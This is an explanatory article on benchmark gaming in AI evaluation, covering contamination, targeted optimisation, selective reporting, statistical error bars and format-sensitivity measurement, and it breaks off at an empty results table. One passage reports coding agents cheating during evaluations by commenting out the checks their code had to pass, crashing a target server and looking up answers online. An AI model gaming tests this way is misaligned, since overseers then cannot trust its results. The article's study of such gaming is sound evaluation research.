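# Diagnosing Benchmark Gaming: Format Sensitivity, Contamination Checks and Saturation

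## What a benchmark score is, and what counts as gaming it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models on the same task. The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded machine translation and vision projects that promised a great deal and wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency gave every team the same data to build with, then marked their systems on data the teams had not seen. Developers now publish a table of benchmark scores with nearly every new AI model.

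A benchmark score can rise because the model got better at the task, because someone fitted the model to the test, or because the test accidentally ended up in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key, so the mark alone can't distinguish them.

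### From questions to a number

OpenBookQA, for example, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on elementary science. The evaluator sends the model a question, four options and an instruction to reply in the form "the answer is (X)". A small program finds the letter in the model's reply, a step called answer extraction. It then compares that letter with the correct one and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The score is the average of these values over all the questions, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

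Other benchmarks are marked differently. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the program compares a final number. For HumanEval, which has 164 small Python exercises, it runs the model's code against tests. When a mechanical check isn't adequate, a second language model may judge the answers. Marking also introduces errors. For example, a correct answer scores zero if the extraction program cannot find the letter the model chose.

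Chatbot Arena, a widely followed leaderboard that began in 2023, rates models by visitors' votes instead of stored answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The bigger the gap between two models' ratings, the more lopsided the expected vote between them.

The prompt an evaluator sends depends on which of two training stages the model has completed. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training, on example conversations and on problems with checkable answers, and turns the base model into an assistant. Evaluators test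 a base model with a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the real question so that the obvious continuation is an answer in the same format.

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it submits a result. Each question in a coding-agent benchmark is a whole task, such as repairing a bug. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. The grader runs tests on the repaired code, usually tests that the agent never sees.

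### How much luck is in the number

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and works out how far the score would move with a different draw. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

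where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. A model that gets 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), about 1.3 points. A 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, so about plus or minus 2.6: anything from 87.4% to 92.6%. On HumanEval's 164 exercises the same 90% would carry plus or minus 4.6.

Comparing two models adds uncertainty, because both scores have sampling error. If two models each get around 90% on separate sets of 500 questions, the difference between them has an interval of about plus or minus 3.7 points, so a two-point lead means very little. When both have answered the same questions, an evaluator can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the models question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. In one of Miller's worked examples, this cuts the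 variance by a third.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 from the simple method. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems made from templates (one story, many possible numbers). The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten versions of each of ten templates, although the simple formula gave nearly the same error bar for both. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the figures were 7.1 points for 40 tasks chosen at random and 9.0 for 40 tasks from just two projects. Qiu also cites work by Bowyer and colleagues that found intervals of this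 kind unreliable for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer.

The standard error measures only random sampling variation, so it can't be used to detect gaming. If a model has memorised all 500 answers, it scores 100%, and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

### Two assumptions behind every score

A score counts as evidence of capability only if the developer built the model without any influence from the test questions and the questions represent the capability the benchmark is named for.

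The holdout assumption is that the test data has been kept away from the model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the whole method to one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out the conditions. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The average error on the test is then a fair estimate of the average error on fresh items of the same kind. Training on the test data breaks its independence from the model. Choosing which model to keep by its test score also does so, though less obviously, because the choice then depends on the test data.

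Even a perfect holdout only supports a claim about more questions of the same kind. Concluding that "this model can reason about images" takes a further argument that the questions measure that ability. Psychologists, who have the same problem with intelligence tests, call this construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Those assumptions need evidence too.

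Benchmarks can fail even when none of their questions have leaked. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher who blogs as shash42 reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark for understanding pictures and text together, can be answered without the pictures. In many multiple-choice tests, the wrong options are artificial additions and the right one stands out. A model can score well on such a test by spotting that option, even if it has never seen the questions. Shash42 concludes that a benchmark measures the simplest way of raising its score, whatever its title, and that its makers should look for that way before other people do.

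### A definition, and the routes to it

Benchmark gaming is raising a benchmark score, intentionally or not, in ways that do not improve the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

The definition deliberately leaves out motive, because evaluators can rarely see it and the score is equally misleading whatever the motive was. Angulo and colleagues make the same choice when they write that saying a model "cheated" describes an outcome, not a motive. The definition also makes gaming a matter of degree. A lot of training raises both the score and the capability, and in those cases only the part of the score increase that the capability gain doesn't explain is gaming.

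Gaming can happen through contamination, targeted optimisation or adaptive overfitting, though people sometimes call these gaming in themselves. Contamination is the entry of test questions, answers or hidden grading rules, exact or rephrased, into a model's training data. It may have no effect, because a model trained on a question once among trillions of words can retain nothing useful from it. Targeted optimisation is training towards a benchmark's style, task types or grader without using its questions. Adaptive overfitting comes from repeatedly using test scores to choose between versions of a model. For example, a team builds twenty versions, tests each one, keeps the best and starts again from there. Each round leaks a little information about the test into the choice, even if the training data contains no test material.

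Coding agents can also game a test on their own while taking it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and found agents commenting out the checks that their code was supposed to pass. On an internal security benchmark, some agents crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the particular vulnerability the task specified, and at least 4.8% of that benchmark's logs contained a success that came from cheating. The search also found agents that went online and found the answer. Angulo and colleagues distinguish looking up answers from exploiting the scorer by asking whether the agent changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer did with an answer already fixed. Better isolation of the test machine stops an agent from looking things up but doesn't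 fix a scorer that can be fooled.

Selective reporting leaves the model alone altogether. The developer has several scores and publishes the flattering one.

The literature uses terms for these practices inconsistently. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three practices in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Benchmarking is evaluation on held-out examples. In "benchmaxxing", a developer optimises towards the benchmark by synthesising similar examples, tuning to its answer format or guessing what the grader rewards, but does not train on the test examples. In "benchleaking", the test examples get into the training data, and the score reflects recall.

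| What happens | Term used here | Qin and colleagues | Angulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter training | contamination | benchleaking | direct contamination |
| Developer trains on similar material, or towards the grader | targeted optimisation | benchmaxxing | distributional contamination, if the model then bypasses the intended reasoning |
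| Developer picks versions by their test scores | adaptive overfitting | no term | no term |
| Agent finds the answer during the test | answer lookup | no term | acquired contamination |
| Agent tricks the scorer | grader exploitation | no term | grader gaming, outside their scheme |
| Developer publishes the best of several scores | selective reporting | no term | no term |

The terms used here differ from those of Qin and colleagues in two ways. Their "benchleaking" implies that recall contributed to the score, whereas "contamination" here means only the exposure, and deciding whether it raised the score takes separate evidence. Their "benchmaxxing" is a criticism, whereas "targeted optimisation" is neutral until somebody has checked whether the gain carries over to other tests.

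Angulo and colleagues describe two further types of contamination. In derivative contamination, the training data include the documents from which the questions were written. In temporal contamination, the training data are more recent than the event that a question asks the model to predict. Keeping the test set private prevents neither, which is why they say it prevents only one of their five types. How much either type matters depends on what the score is claimed to measure. A knowledge quiz is meant to test what a model learned from such documents, but a forecasting test is invalid if the model was trained on data from after the event.

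### Goodhart's law

People discussing gaming often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark score rises mostly through changes that make a model better, until people start targeting the score and find easier ways to raise it.

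Goodhart's law is a sound warning to anyone designing a benchmark, but it is nearly useless as a diagnostic because every benchmark that people care about is a target. It applies equally to a score that a leak has raised by twenty points and to one that nobody has interfered with, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide which scores to distrust or how far to mark them down. The claim that a targeted measure "ceases to be a good measure" is also too strong, since a score affected by some gaming can still carry a good deal of information.

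### Hard cases

**Practising the answer format.** Suppose a model knows that the answer is (B) but writes a paragraph in which the extraction program finds no letter. Its developer trains it to finish with "the answer is (B)", and the score goes up. Qin and colleagues count this as benchmaxxing. It also strictly meets the definition of gaming above, because the model knows no more science than before. But the old score was too low, and the new one describes the model better. The training distorts comparisons with models that have not had it. Few-shot prompts also teach a base model the format, at test time, but this is accepted because every model in the comparison gets the same help. The gain from format training is limited. If the extraction program was discarding 4% of a model's answers even though they were right, the training can add at most four points. If the benchmark is meant to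 measure instruction-following, replying in the required form is part of the capability being tested, so the objection does not apply.

A developer might generate a hundred thousand synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K and train a model on them. The model may improve at arithmetic reasoning in general, or only at that kind of word problem. We can't tell whether this counts as gaming under the definition until someone tests the model on other kinds of problems.

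Some researchers would call it contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses the term "domain-level contamination" for training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, and gives two random halves of one benchmark as the example. That seems too broad. Hardt describes training on one random part of a dataset and testing on another as the basis of the field, and a definition that counts this standard method as contamination can't be used to show that someone did something wrong. Angulo and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which the evaluator chooses, before scoring, a set of changes that should make no difference to someone with the skill (new names, different numbers, an irrelevant clause) and then reports the scores with and without them. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, that the model learned the pattern.

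Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran roughly this kind of experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is 500 static prompts judged by a language model, and so proves nothing about votes from real people. That objection is fair with respect to the Arena, but the result is still an example of targeted optimisation, because gaming by this route should produce a large gain on the test and little improvement elsewhere.

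**An accidental leak that the developer discloses**

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs its own benchmark for coding agents, CursorBench. *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, a March 2026 post by Jain, explains that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase, so Jain thought models were less likely to have seen them.

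Four months later Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. It was SpaceXAI's first release since buying Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so one company now owned both the model and the test. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data. Cursor said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though "the exact impact is unclear", and that it had therefore left the result out of the announcement. It did list the result on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and a note about the leak. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on its high setting, level with Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same setting. The leaderboard for version 4.0, which has new tasks, includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but no longer lists 4.5.

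By the company's own account, this was contamination, assuming that the snapshot held at least some of the reference solutions, which is hard to doubt if it gave an advantage. If it did hold them, this was also gaming as defined above, even though it was unintentional. Disclosing the problem with an asterisk does not make the 66.7% any less inflated. It lets readers discount the score, but nobody has published by how much. Grok 4.5 also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents, and CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor sessions. Deleting the snapshot does not remove that overlap. Training on this data is targeted optimisation, but towards the work that Cursor's customers do, so a good part of any resulting gain may be real.

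**Publishing the best of many private variants.** The main charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Chatbot Arena let certain companies test many unreleased models privately and then publish the score of whichever they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do the same.

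Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus noise from the limited number of votes. The highest of several noisy readings is, on average, too high. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the highest of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten about 1.5, and the highest of fifty about 2.2. To check that this happens in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

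LMArena answered that the two intervals overlap and the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but it supports the complaint. The copies' scores differ only by luck, so a developer who publishes 1069 and withdraws 1052 has raised a score with no change in capability, which is a nearly pure case of gaming under the definition.

The critics overstated the size of the effect. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the body of the paper gives about 50 points from twenty. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena pointed out that the result depends on a spread the critics chose themselves. The intervals on the two Aya copies were about 20 points either way, which implies noise with a standard deviation of around 10. Noise of that size would give the best of ten identical variants about 15 extra points. For a gain of 100, the variants'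 scores would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than chance in the voting would produce, so voters would really prefer some variants to others. LMArena's estimate of the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The part of the gain that comes from luck is gaming through selective reporting, but the part that comes from real differences between variants is harder to classify. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right if the capability in question is pleasing Arena voters. But if readers take the rating as a sign of general quality, choosing among 27 variants by their Arena scores is adaptive overfitting.

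LMArena's best argument is that votes keep coming in after a release, which shrinks the part of a rating that is due to luck. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. A lucky score on a fixed benchmark doesn't fade this way, because the benchmark gets no new votes.

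## What a symptom can prove

An evaluator who suspects gaming usually can't see the training data. The evidence is a symptom: a pattern in scores or outputs that is more likely when gaming has happened than when it hasn't. Nearly every diagnosis in this field goes from symptom to verdict by the same argument:

1. If the score reflected only the capability, it would survive a certain change to the test, such as new wording or new questions.
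2. It did not survive.
3. No other explanation fits as well as gaming.
4. So gaming inflated the score.

A measured drop in score shows only that something besides the capability affected one of the two scores, so the argument depends mainly on ruling out the other explanations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom such as sensitivity to prompt format does not identify its cause, and that a diagnosis needs separate evidence of the mechanism.

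### The rival explanations

A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder. The classic case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Vision researchers had reused it for so long that adaptive overfitting was a reasonable suspicion. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure, and models did 11 to 14 points worse on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the team attributed the drop to subtle differences in data collection, because the gap was narrower for newer models and overfitting should not shrink over time.

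*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to how Recht's team matched old and new photographs. The team used the share of annotators who accepted the label, a rough measure of how easy a photograph is. With about ten annotators per photograph, that share is noisy. The candidate photographs were probably less clear on average than ImageNet's, so a high share among them was often partly due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 annotators, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

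Chance also produces gaps, and an evaluator who runs more tests will tend to find more of them. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compared five open models' accuracy on published questions from two benchmarks with their accuracy on private rewrites. Their own method flagged none of the ten model-benchmark pairs. An older method they also ran, which compares a model's confidence on the two versions, flagged one, with a p-value of 0.017. Even if every model is clean, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test.

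Grading errors can look like a change in ability. In the same audit, a limit of 320 tokens (word fragments) cut off about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to GSM8K problems. With a 768-token limit and a more tolerant answer extractor, the model's score rose from 71% to 93%. The shorter limit lowered scores on the published and rewritten questions about equally, so it didn't create a false gap between them. It would have done so if the model had given longer answers to the rewritten questions.

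Some models do worse after any change of wording, whether or not they have seen the benchmark. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean base models lost about 21 points when the questions in HellaSwag, a commonsense test, were paraphrased. The paraphrases may have been harder, but either way the drop wasn't due to gaming. Brittleness is a real defect and a reason to doubt the capability, but it can occur without anyone fitting the model to the test.

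A performance that seems too good, such as a score near the ceiling, may reflect real mastery rather than memorized answers. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a model give the final answer to a multi-step problem immediately, without written working. A correct answer suggests memory, but a strong model might do the arithmetic without writing it out. So they also test the model on versions with the same logical structure but new numbers and wording. If it does equally well on those, they attribute its success to ability.

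Several of these explanations can be partly true at once. In a 12-point drop, harder questions might account for five points, bad luck for two and gaming for five. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much each one contributes.

### The counterfactual score

Settling this would require the counterfactual score, which is what the same model would have scored if nobody had fitted it to the benchmark. Inflation is the reported score minus the counterfactual score.

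Nobody outside the developer can observe how a large commercial model would have behaved if it had not been trained on particular data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Outsiders don't know the training set or the exact procedure, and even if they did, they would have to train new large models without the data in question, which costs far too much.

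Removing credit for leaked questions also doesn't recover the score a model would have earned without the leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes this adjustment for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, whose HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, or six exercises out of 164. But a model that had never seen those small exercises would probably have solved many of them. Its score without the leak lies roughly between the adjusted and original scores, which in this case span almost the whole scale.

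Evaluators use controls instead: things they can measure that ought to behave as the counterfactual would. With fresh questions, the control is the same model on a different test. Opoku and Banahene write the gap between published questions and their rewrites as

$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

where Δ is the measured gap, τ the part due to exposure, and *b* the gap the model would have shown anyway. To estimate *b*, they write questions that have never been public, rewrite them in the same way, and measure the gap there. If a model does 8 points better on the published wording of the benchmark, and 3 points better on the first wording of the private questions, about 5 points are left for exposure.

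The subtraction assumes that rewriting does the same damage in both sets, so the method requires the evaluator to state how much the damage might differ. In one simulation, the true difference was 5 points but the assumed difference was zero, and the resulting intervals contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time. Noise in the control can also distort the result. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 1.5 points higher on published science questions than on their rewrites, a negligible difference, but 8.8 points lower on the original wording of 40 private questions than on their rewrites. Subtracting gives an apparent exposure effect of about 10 points, but nearly all of it comes from the control figure, which has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

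A model cannot have seen questions written after its training cutoff, but they are an imperfect control. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer text differs from older text in other ways, including the events it mentions, so a gap in scores between old and new questions may come from their dates rather than from the model having seen the old ones.

Results from reference models, which are other models tested on the same questions, can help correct for differences in difficulty between tests. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a suspect model that scores 60% on a reference test and 72% on the original, a raw gap of 12 points. But the original is much harder, and based on the reference models' results, a model that scores 60% on the reference test should score about 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points. In other cases the same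 correction shrinks the gap or removes it. The reference models may themselves have inflated scores, which Dekoninck and colleagues accept because it only makes the test more conservative. However, if every developer has fitted its models to a benchmark to a similar degree, the comparison will not detect the inflation.

Models with a known training history come closest to a real counterfactual. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) trained matched pairs of models, giving only one model in each pair the hidden answer to a given task, and measured gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points. Those gains are specific to that leak and don't transfer to other models. Clean and deliberately contaminated models are more widely useful for testing the checks themselves.

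### What a positive or negative result is worth

The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of clean models that a check flags. The false-negative rate is the share of gamed models that it misses, and the detection rate is one minus that.

Doctors combine these into a likelihood ratio: the probability of a test result if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability of the same result if the patient doesn't. For a check on gaming, the ratios for a positive and a negative result are

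$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \qquad LR_- = \frac{\text{false-negative rate}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

*Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009), a tutorial for eye doctors, explains how to use a likelihood ratio to update a probability after a test. If the prior probability is *p*, the prior odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability.

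In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 300 have gamed scores, so the prior probability of gaming is 30%. A hypothetical check correctly flags 240 of those 300 (80%) and falsely flags 70 of the other 700 (10%). Of the 310 flagged models, 240 have gamed scores, or about 77%. Multiplying the prior odds (300/700) by the likelihood ratio (80%/10%) gives posterior odds of about 3.43, which convert to the same probability (3.43/4.43, or about 77%).

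If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the check flags the same 240 gamed models and 210 clean ones, so a flagged model has only a 53% chance of being gamed. The likelihood ratio drops from 8, which Parikh and colleagues class as a moderate increase in likelihood, to 2.7, which they class as a small one.

At the original 10% false-alarm rate, the check clears 630 clean models and misses 60 gamed ones, so a cleared model has a 60/690, or about 9%, chance of being gamed. A negative result is reassuring here only because the check detects most gaming. If it detected 30% of gamed models, it would miss 210, and a negative result would lower the probability of gaming only from 30% to 25%.

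| Prior | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of gaming after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1% |

The bottom row uses the same check as the top row but a lower prior. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example for software that detects AI-written essays: the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written goes from about 16% to 95% when only the proportion of AI-written essays changes. Nobody knows the right prior for benchmark gaming. Lan and colleagues report a "contamination confidence" that starts at 0.5 when there is no evidence, which is high for an accusation. Parikh and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several sensible priors, which seems better here. If the verdict changes between priors of 10% and 40%, the check is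 inconclusive.

"No evidence of contamination" can mean that a benchmark is clean or that the check was too weak to find anything, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) note in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* In their approximation, the number of questions an evaluator needs grows with the inverse square of the share that leaked. If having seen a question shifts the check's reading by half a standard deviation, detecting a leak of half the benchmark takes about 100 questions, and detecting a leak of a tenth takes about 2,500, for an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. By this estimate, HumanEval's 164 exercises are far too few to reliably detect a leak of a tenth. These figures are rough, because the formula was unreliable for small samples in their own trials.

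Some checks can detect contamination but can't rule it out. For example, benchmark makers can plant a long random string in the benchmark's files. If a model reproduces the string, text from the benchmark almost certainly entered its training data or its prompt. If the model doesn't reproduce it, *AgentFairBench* (2026) treats this as weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because paraphrased questions can enter the training data without the string.

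All these calculations need a false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish one for most checks on large models, because that would require versions of the same model trained without the data. Random strings are an exception. If a benchmark's makers pick one string at random from a million to include in the benchmark, and the model gives it the highest probability, the chance of that happening without training on the string is at most one in a million.

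### When symptoms share a cause

Suppose a model loses points when the evaluator reformats the questions, and also loses points on fresh questions. If the two symptoms were independent, the evaluator could multiply their likelihood ratios. Two positive results from checks like the one above, each with a ratio of 8, would raise a 30% prior to more than 96%.

But a generally brittle model will show both symptoms, since new questions also use new wording. A lucky original score will also produce both, because both checks measure the drop from that score. The checks need to be independent *among clean models*, and these shared innocent causes mean they are not.

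Medical testing shows how large the error from assuming independence can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on a repeated stool test for bowel cancer. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the false positives were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did.

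About half of the cancer-free people who tested positive once tested positive again. If, similarly, half the clean models that fail the invented check also fail a second one, and nine in ten of the gamed models do, the second failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. It raises the probability of gaming from 77% to 86%, not to 96%. If the second check always agrees with the first, it adds no evidence. Shihab and colleagues apply the same principle within a single check by counting all of a model's attempts at one question, even twenty, as one observation.

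### Exposure, inflation, size and intent

Reports of gaming often conflate four conclusions that need different evidence: that the model saw the test, that its score is inflated, that the inflation is large, and that someone intended it.

Seeing a benchmark question in training doesn't always inflate a model's score. Even if the model remembers the question, it might have answered correctly anyway. Scores can also be inflated without exposure. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that doesn't generalise, whatever the cause. A positive result from their method is therefore evidence of inflation, but it doesn't prove a leak, because adaptive overfitting could produce the same result.

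A gap's statistical significance is a poor guide to its size. When accuracy is around 90%, a one-point gap between two sets of 10,000 questions is larger than chance would usually produce, but a five-point gap between two sets of 164 is not. Score inflation can also be much larger than the gap, because some of the benefit of a leak can carry over to reworded questions. When Opoku and Banahene planted leaks, models gained 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 on unseen paraphrases, so comparing the two would have revealed only 6 points of the gain.

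A score can't show whether a developer meant to inflate it. Paraphrased test questions in a training set are sometimes an attempt to evade detection, but Lan and colleagues list innocent ways they can get there, such as online discussions that reword the questions or synthetic data from another model that happens to resemble the benchmark. Evidence of intent has to come from documents, staff or the developer's own account. Cursor's disclosure about Grok 4.5 is unusual because it covers three of the four conclusions, all but the size of the inflation.

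## Format sensitivity: how it is measured and how large it is

Format sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when an evaluator presents the questions differently but asks the same thing. It is the easiest symptom to look for, because the evaluator needs no new questions and no access to the training data.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from a school science test: "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The options are A. heat, B. light, C. solar and D. electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly picks A. When the evaluator rotates the options to put heat at B, then C, then D, the model still picks A and is wrong each time. The content has some influence, since heat gets 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in the three rotated versions, but the option at A gets the rest. The model therefore scores 1 on this question if the benchmark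 lists heat first and 0 otherwise.

### Which changes leave the question alone

| Change | Example | Does it ask the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | "Answer:" becomes "Answer -" | Yes |
| Capitals | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER:" | Yes |
| Option labels | A, B, C, D become I, II, III, IV | Yes, if the instructions use the new labels too |
| Option order | heat moves from first to last | Yes, unless an option refers to other options |
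| Output wrapper | reply with a letter, or with a JSON object (a format that programs can read) | Same science, plus a test of following instructions |
| Paraphrase | "What kind of energy comes from a radiator?" | Usually |

Changing separators, capitals or spacing surely doesn't alter a question's meaning if the evaluator leaves the question's own text alone. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, change capitals only in template words such as "Passage" and "Answer". Reordering the options is nearly as safe, but the meaning of options like "all of the above" or "both A and B" depends on the order. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, checked three subjects by hand and rewrote questions with such options before shuffling the options.

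A paraphrase can change a question's meaning without anyone noticing. If the evaluator writes "Which type of energy does a radiator radiate?", "light" becomes easier to defend as an answer, because radiant heat is mostly infrared light. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check its paraphrases, typos and other edits, and added three human annotators for the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the edit kept all the crucial information. This is good evidence that the right answer stayed the same, but a question with typos or missing words can still be harder to read.

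*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. Without options, a model can't rule out implausible answers and guess among the rest, so a lower score may just mean that the task got harder.

### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread, which measures sensitivity to the harmless kind of change:

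1. The evaluator describes the prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a slot for text, and a connector such as a line break joins the fields.
2. The program swaps the separators, connectors, capitals and numbering for others that people commonly use, and draws a random sample of the resulting formats. The questions, the instructions and the solved examples otherwise stay fixed.
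3. It estimates the model's accuracy under each format and reports the gap between the best and the worst.

For formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the spread is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions would take 800,000 answers. FormatSpread tests formats on small batches and uses most of its answers on those that look likely to be the best, then does the same for the worst. With about 5% of the answers, it gets within two points of the true spread.

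Sclar and colleagues measured format sensitivity on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random formats for each. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. A gap remained with larger models, more solved examples and instruction training. In an extreme case, deleting two colons from the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Later papers often quote the study's maximum spread of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. That figure is now dated. It was the worst case found for a 2023 model, and it is a poor guide to the spread on a typical task even for models of that time. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats, although the spread on its worst task reached 56.

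The more lasting result is that changing the format can reverse which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B under pairs of formats. 14% of the time, the model that led by at least two points under one format trailed by at least two under the other. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so evaluators using different formats could have confidently published opposite conclusions.

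The range between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tested. Going from ten to twenty would add at least five points on about 17% of the tasks. Chance also inflates the range. Suppose any two formats give different results on 10% of 1,000 questions, equally often in each direction. No format is better than another, but the best of ten will still beat the worst by about two points on average. The median range of 7.5 points is well above that, but a reported range of two or three points may be due to chance.

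### The Format Sensitivity Index

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tests five families of output wrappers: a plain request for the answer alone, a strict JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between start and end markers, and reasoning followed by a final answer. Four models each answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks five times under every wrapper, for a total of 140,000 answers.

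Wrappers differ in length, and prompt length might itself affect accuracy, so Mehta padded the prompts for each benchmark with blank space until they had the same number of characters. Token counts still differed between wrappers by a median of 4.1%. Keeping only the prompts whose token counts matched within 5% hardly changed the average result (39.4 points instead of 39.1).

The Format Sensitivity Index is the accuracy under the best wrapper minus the accuracy under the worst, for one model on one benchmark. A companion index does the same for parseability, the share of replies in which the grading program could find an answer. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the results in percentage points were:

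| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in parseability |
|---|---|---|
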